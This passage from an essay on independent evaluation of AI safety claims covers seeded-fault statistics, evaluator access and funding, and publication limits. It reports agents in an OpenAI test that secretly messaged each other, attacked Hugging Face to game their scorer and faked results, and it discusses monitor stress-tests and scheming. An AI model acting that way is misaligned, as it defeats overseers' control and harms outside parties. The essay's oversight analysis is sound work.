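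Over 12 weeks, the outsider would add the faults to ordinary changes in a copy of the platform, at about five a week. GenBrain AI has reported fixing about seven bugs a week, so the extra ones shouldn't lead the agents to check changes more strictly than usual. The outsider would also submit harmless changes, to measure false alarms, and run the company's ordinary automated tests on the same 59 faults. If those tests alone caught 55, the agents could have caught at most four more.

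The number 59 comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of getting through *n* independent faults without a miss falls below 5% at *n* = 59. With a miss rate of 1%, it takes 299 faults. The vendor can also plan to allow one miss, which takes more faults:

| To show a miss rate below | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
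| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These limits are one-sided, which is reasonable when readers worry only that the miss rate is too high. Calboreanu's interval is two-sided, and by that stricter convention a vendor would have to catch 72 out of 72 faults to show a miss rate below 5%.

The vendor has to choose a column before it starts. Suppose it plans to test 59 faults but extends the test to 93 if the mechanism misses one. A mechanism with a true miss rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the vendor secretly ran ten separate tests of 59 faults and published only a clean one, the same mechanism would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one clean result.

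A good mechanism can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 59 faults only about 30% of the time. A vendor that expects a few misses should plan a larger test, and should publish the result and its interval whether or not the result meets the target.

The calculation depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that the faults are independent. Suppose the outsider wrote 15 versions of each of GenBrain AI's four bugs. If results for versions of the same bug had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 faults would count as only about 7.5 independent ones, and a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above about 33%. The outsider should therefore write many different faults instead of many versions of a few.

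The other assumption, that the seeded faults represent real ones, is harder to meet. Because the outsider drew the 59 at random from the pool, the 5% limit applies to the pool, and drawing more faults from it cannot show that the limit also applies to real bugs. The company can help by supplying its full history of bugs, including those that customers found. Even then, a perfect score would support only the claim that its agents catch most faults of these kinds.

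### Confidentiality, cost and tuning to the test

Vendors have good reason to withhold customers' data and details of a filter that would help attackers, but they can often remove the text from their logs and release the decisions and labels. Calboreanu withheld the code and the Jira records because they contain clients' information, but could probably have released one row per run with its type, the kind of alert and the outcome. Vendors can also include a few redacted examples. McCaslin and colleagues show a question about weapons with the dangerous parts blacked out, and a reader can still see how difficult the question is. An outside body can inspect the records that vendors can't release and confirm what they report, though readers then have to trust that body.

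The workload is a more serious problem for small firms. Reading the 800 outputs for the invented filter would take about 27 hours at two minutes each, which even a start-up can manage. Writing the report shouldn't add much, since McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Seeded faults take more work, because somebody has to write, insert and remove each one. A firm that can seed only 29 can still show a miss rate below 10%, and one that can't seed any can report that it doesn't know its miss rate. Several firms could share a pool of faults, but more people would then know what was in it.

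After each test, a vendor will tune its system to fix whatever got through. The outsider can limit the effect of this by drawing new faults each time, and a pool of 300 faults is enough for five tests of 59. The vendor will still gradually learn what sort of fault this outsider writes, so somebody else should eventually write a new pool. Registering every test also helps, because readers can then be more cautious about a clean result on the fifth attempt than on the first.

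## What would make an evaluation independent?

An evaluation is independent to the extent that the vendor doesn't control what the evaluators see, what they ask, how they earn money, what they publish, or what counts as a failure. None of the recent evaluations described below meets all five conditions. Evaluators who get deep access to a company usually have to accept limits on what they examine or publish, while those who choose their own questions often have to work from public documents.

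### Three degrees of independence

In a self-assessment, the vendor designs the test, runs it and publishes the result. Commissioned and independent evaluations both involve an outside body, but the vendor keeps some control over the scope, method or publication of a commissioned evaluation and has none over an independent one.

Claude Code's auto mode has had all three kinds of evaluation. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions was a self-assessment, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs ran commissioned tests, and the researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich who found the 81% miss rate worked independently.

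Companies and evaluators don't always use these terms this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as tests that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. Additional evidence can count against a claim, but only if the assessor is free to seek and publish it. METR describes its August 2026 report on OpenAI as an independent investigation. METR took no fee, but OpenAI agreed to the questions beforehand and could remove any non-public information. By the definition used here, the report is a commissioned evaluation, though METR had unusual freedom in conducting it.

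### Access: six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

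Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected that way can show how agents broke in, but not what share of the agents on the message board joined the attack, because those that stayed out would mostly be missing. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board.

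METR then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is the same idea as reading a random sample of a filter's unflagged outputs, and METR could do it only because it had two overlapping records, the messages and the transcripts. An evaluator with a single file chosen by the vendor cannot find out what the vendor left out.

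METR could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems. It also could not question the main model, which supplied about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had locked it away, even from its own researchers. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, or a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it provides no evidence on whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

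At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that the agents had faked. METR found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out more convincing ones. Full access to a log is less useful if the system under investigation can write to it.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the analysis. Other instances of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. One analysis agent's description of an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR had a second agent review the case, and that agent wrote that the first might have overstated the concern, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. METR noticed no outright lies, but it isn't confident that it would have detected them.

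An evaluator could reduce this problem by having another developer's model read the same records. OpenAI would probably refuse to send raw transcripts to a competitor, but the evaluator could run an openly available model on OpenAI's premises. The evaluator could then compare both models' verdicts with those of people who had read a sample of the records.

METR had already tried a broader arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Covering four companies in the same month allows comparison between them, and working with several companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one.

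Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to have evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them, although the Wall Street Journal reported that the company excludes some categories, such as the design of its models.

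OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would follow Anthropic. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length. They give the assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But the engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they provide nothing like employee-level access. That is hard to dispute, since an assessor who can't read the internal chat will have trouble finding a problem that nobody has put in a formal document.

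Evaluators sometimes also need to keep their tests secret from the vendor, since a vendor that has seen a test can tune its product to pass it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which an evaluator runs confidential questions on a Google model and, in the company's words, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The report also notes that MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, keeps unused questions in reserve to replace old ones in its safety benchmark.

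### Scope: a review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Access to the model alone is of limited use to an evaluator. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It concludes from Gemini's test results that the model lacks these abilities.

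Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried to show that DeepMind's argument fails. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They chose their own questions and worked mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

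The reviewers count about three distinct tests of situational awareness instead of eleven, because nine of the eleven all check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. They add that a model could fail these tests because it uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

They also question whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. This happened without anyone hiding anything, because the software had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

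The argument that matters most for governance claims is that test scores, however good, concern only the product. Barrett and colleagues identify four things the scores leave open:

- whether the company controls changes to the model, since a result for one version doesn't carry over to an altered one
- whether the test itself is sound, since a model used inside the company might be able to edit the software that tests it
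- whether anybody has the authority to stop a release when managers are under commercial pressure
- whether the people who run the tests are competent and learn from past incidents.

The logic is sound, and other safety-critical industries already work this way. Aircraft makers have to satisfy regulators about how they design and build an aircraft as well as how it performs in tests. But the reviewers could show only that DeepMind's published safety case lacks this evidence, and DeepMind may have good change control that it didn't describe. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, so if DeepMind meant it as research, some of their criticisms address a claim DeepMind wasn't making.

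The reviewers used a framework called Assurance 2.0 and report that it helped them find important problems. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop it, so this claim is also a self-assessment and deserves the same scrutiny. However, a reader can check each criticism of DeepMind without trusting the framework.

The review took about four person-months. That is a small effort for a company of Google's size, but slow for one that updates its models every few weeks. The reviewers leave open whether a faster cycle is possible.

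### How to test a governance claim

A governance claim contains three smaller claims, each needing different evidence: that a control exists, that it operated throughout a period, and that it reduced harm.

Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve every change to its live service. To check that this control exists, an auditor can read the rule and then try to release an unapproved change in a test copy of the service. If the software blocks the release, the control exists on that day.

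To check that the approval requirement was followed, the auditor draws 60 of the 2,400 changes at random and looks for the approval of each. The sample has to come from the record of releases, because a change that nobody approved would not appear in the record of approvals. If all 60 have an approval, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for the share of changes without one. That still allows for up to 120 unapproved changes, and one bad change is enough to cause a serious failure.

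Neither check shows that the engineers read what they approved. The auditor needs seeded faults and a comparison to test that. If the engineers catch 20% of the faulty changes they see, and the company follows its review policy 95% of the time, the control stops about 19% of faulty changes. The company could truthfully say that it follows its review policy in 95% of cases, and customers would probably assume that the control is much more effective than it is.

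In SOC 2, a widely used scheme for auditing computer services, a Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls operated over a period, often several months. Neither report measures how much harm the controls prevented.

GenBrain AI has a rule that another agent must verify each repair. It is less clear whether agents followed it, since the founder found that they often gave only a written assurance that a task was done. An auditor could repeat his count on a random sample, but measuring the rule's effect on harm would require a seeded test.

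Some controls rarely operate. If a company has never used its emergency shutdown, the auditor has no record to sample and has to watch a drill. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to supply evidence that controls "were actually applied" in the setting a safety case describes, along with examples of failures and near misses. They point out that nobody can usefully review a claim that "default oversight exists" without knowing what the oversight consists of.

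Evaluators have begun to work on the third question. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and published the results in October 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks on a similar test of Anthropic's monitors, with a similar result. Tests like these can show that a control fails in certain ways, but they don't measure its miss rate, because the testers look for weak points instead of sampling typical cases.

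### Who pays the evaluator

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 of credits on the analysis. METR could use the credits only for that work, and the amount is small compared with the about $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026.

METR depends on companies more for access than for money. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again. It says these considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. But taking no money from a company isn't enough to make an evaluator independent of it,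 since OpenAI could still hurt METR by not inviting it back.

Anthropic partly recognises this in its criteria, which say evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models. That may make the models safer, but the work is closer to contract work than to an audit.

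Credit ratings show what can go wrong when the seller chooses and pays the examiner. Bond issuers pay rating agencies to grade their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This happened partly because the agencies used bad models of the housing market. But an issuer that disliked one agency's grade could also go to another, and a high grade was valuable even if it was uninformative, because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds.

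As with secret repeat tests, a vendor that tries several examiners and publishes only a pass can make a strict test weak. A dangerous product with a 20% chance of passing with any one examiner has about a 67% chance of passing with at least one of five. Examiners who use similar methods would make similar mistakes, which would lower that figure but wouldn't remove the problem.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) nevertheless proposes that governments license private regulators, set the outcomes they must achieve and require AI companies to hire one. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) The best argument for this is that few governments can match the salaries or speed of AI companies, while competing private firms could develop better tests. A government could also withdraw the licence of a regulator that was too lenient.

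The rating agencies are a serious objection to that last point, because the large ones already had official recognition from the US securities regulator, and this didn't stop them. Having someone check the evaluators' results against reality seems to be what matters. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors under the ordinary system, where factories chose and paid them, routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team remeasure some of the emissions. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report a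 reading falsely as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them had the most effect. Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy for AI. Remeasurement is harder because no instrument shows how many dangerous actions a monitor missed, whereas a second team can take a new reading from a chimney. A regulator could approximate remeasurement by planting faults that only it knows about and seeing which auditors report them.

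### Freedom to publish

If an evaluator sees everything but can publish little of it, readers can check little of the evaluation. The Hugging Face investigation was fairly open, although OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had over 100. METR paraphrased the others and stated that, apart from redactions it noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

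A later assessment of Anthropic was much less open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which may well be a good one, was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement, just as readers of a self-assessment have to trust the vendor's.

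The rules METR worked under reduce the damage. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

Anthropic has promised narrower redactions for its embedded evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those at the middle level don't. At the highest level, which so far includes only METR, Anthropic can request redactions only in defined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The assessment of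 5 November was published three weeks after this announcement but was still subject to the wider right to redact anything non-public. Readers of METR's next report should check which terms applied.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research rightly lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Worryingly, Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. But if an employee told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety check and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need other evidence, such as a written record, to publish the claim. Transluce can't tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

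### Freedom to speak: the OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators get much of their information from the company's staff, so the staff's freedom to talk affects the quality of the evaluation. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

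The three believe OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that managers told him, but did not put in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had access from earlier work, had asked the company to remove it, opened the message by mistake and reported it immediately.

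OpenAI rejects this. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes in full, the company says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried NPR's story, reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the letter the three had published.

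The Wall Street Journal later reported more of the background in a story that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After The Information published details about the design of OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September, OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. Some of the messages were set to disappear. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed the researchers. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

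Outsiders can't settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but they are also a common security precaution. OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. A company can legitimately protect its designs, and an employee who leaked them would have no claim to protection just because the recipient worked on safety. But OpenAI also investigated the leak, judged the evidence and decided what to publish, so its account is a self-assessment, like a vendor's report on its own filter. A neutral investigator with access to the messages could give a much more reliable account.

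The dismissals may weaken later evaluations even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since employees can't tell from OpenAI's public statements which conversations with METR would have been acceptable. Written rules would help. Anthropic's instruction to share everything with METR except listed categories lets employees know beforehand whether they are breaking a rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight exists.

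The case also shows that an evaluator can be independent of a company without being neutral. Before he joined the investigation, Greenblatt had publicly called for one, and he had drafted a proposal asking companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Evaluators should disclose such positions as they would a financial interest. His views don't make METR's findings wrong, and an investigator with no opinions about AI safety would probably know little about it.

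Outside researchers who find a flaw without an invitation need a different kind of protection. In software security, companies commonly promise not to sue people who report a weakness in good faith. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes something similar for AI: a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a central body that passes each report to every company whose product may share the flaw. The central body matters because many products run on the same few models, so a trick that gets past one company's filter may well work on another's.

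Publishing a flaw can help attackers. A publication deadline mostly solves this problem by giving the company time to fix the flaw without letting it keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies should not retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain conditions, and may generally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Some flaws in language models have no known fix, though, and a deadline doesn't solve the problem for those.

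### Agreed criteria

Even an evaluator with full access and freedom needs to know what counts as a failure. DeepMind claims in its safety case that Gemini can't cause "severe harm" but doesn't define the term. Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. Another team could have chosen a threshold ten times higher and reached a different conclusion in good faith.

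Singapore has tried to develop criteria through practice. In 2025 its government-established AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair first had to decide which failures mattered for the product being tested. The pilot's advice includes checking a system's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, and using AI models to grade results only with care. This advice matches METR's experience with its analysis agents. The government followed the pilot with a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

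An organisation that uses a tool, such as a hospital, suffers if the tool fails, so when it commissions an evaluation it has a reason to want faults found. Tests arranged by a model's developer lack this advantage. The organisation may also have a reason to keep faults quiet once it has told patients that the tool is safe. A reader should still treat these as commissioned evaluations, but the client's interests are more mixed than a seller's.

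Other groups are trying to standardise how thorough an audit is. According to MINT Research, AVERI, an organisation Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has a framework that defines four AI Assurance Levels. A scale like this would let readers distinguish a quick look at public documents from a deep inspection, since companies might call both audits.

Evaluators are cautious about what their methods can establish. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion trials that represent real use, without a single failure. No evaluator of AI systems can do that by testing alone.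 When OpenAI introduced its embedded assessments, it acknowledged that the norms for them "have yet to be standardized".

### What laws and pledges check

Most current rules are better at establishing that a process exists than that it works:

| Rule or pledge | What it involves | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Mostly what works, including how safeguards hold up |
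| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Suited to whether controls operated during the year |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Approved private bodies certify developers | Depends on each body's standards |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | AI auditors enrol with the state | The auditors, not the AI systems |
| White House accord | Companies work with outside auditors or evaluators | Mainly that the arrangements exist |
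| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR assesses risks, incidents and safety practices | Potentially both |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four limited studies of training, tests and monitoring | Parts of what works |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a real test, but it has important exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The company itself makes the case that its model is similar, so a self-assessment can determine whether an outside assessment happens.

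An annual audit, as in the Illinois measure, can establish that a company followed its rules during the year. It can show whether those rules prevent harm only if the auditors also run tests, such as seeded faults. For a product that changes monthly, the auditors would also need to sample versions from across the year instead of examining only the one in use during the audit.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification without requiring it, but the certificate would be valuable even if the examiner was lenient, which is also the most dangerous feature of credit ratings. The bill's merits therefore depend on how strictly the state would supervise the certifiers. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem by having auditors enrol with a state agency and letting people report misconduct.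 A public list makes it easier to find a bad auditor's other clients, but enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor is skilled.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the widest reach among leading American developers, since Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could keep its promise even if the evaluator it hired had a narrow brief, no access to logs and no right to publish.

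That leaves the two companies' own pledges, which a later management could withdraw. Anthropic's pledge has better terms because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's four studies address some very useful questions, such as whether its monitoring would detect a model working against it. But thezvi points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's study is also narrower than METR proposed. It covers misbehaviour in one large training run, and a broader test of OpenAI's monitors still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.
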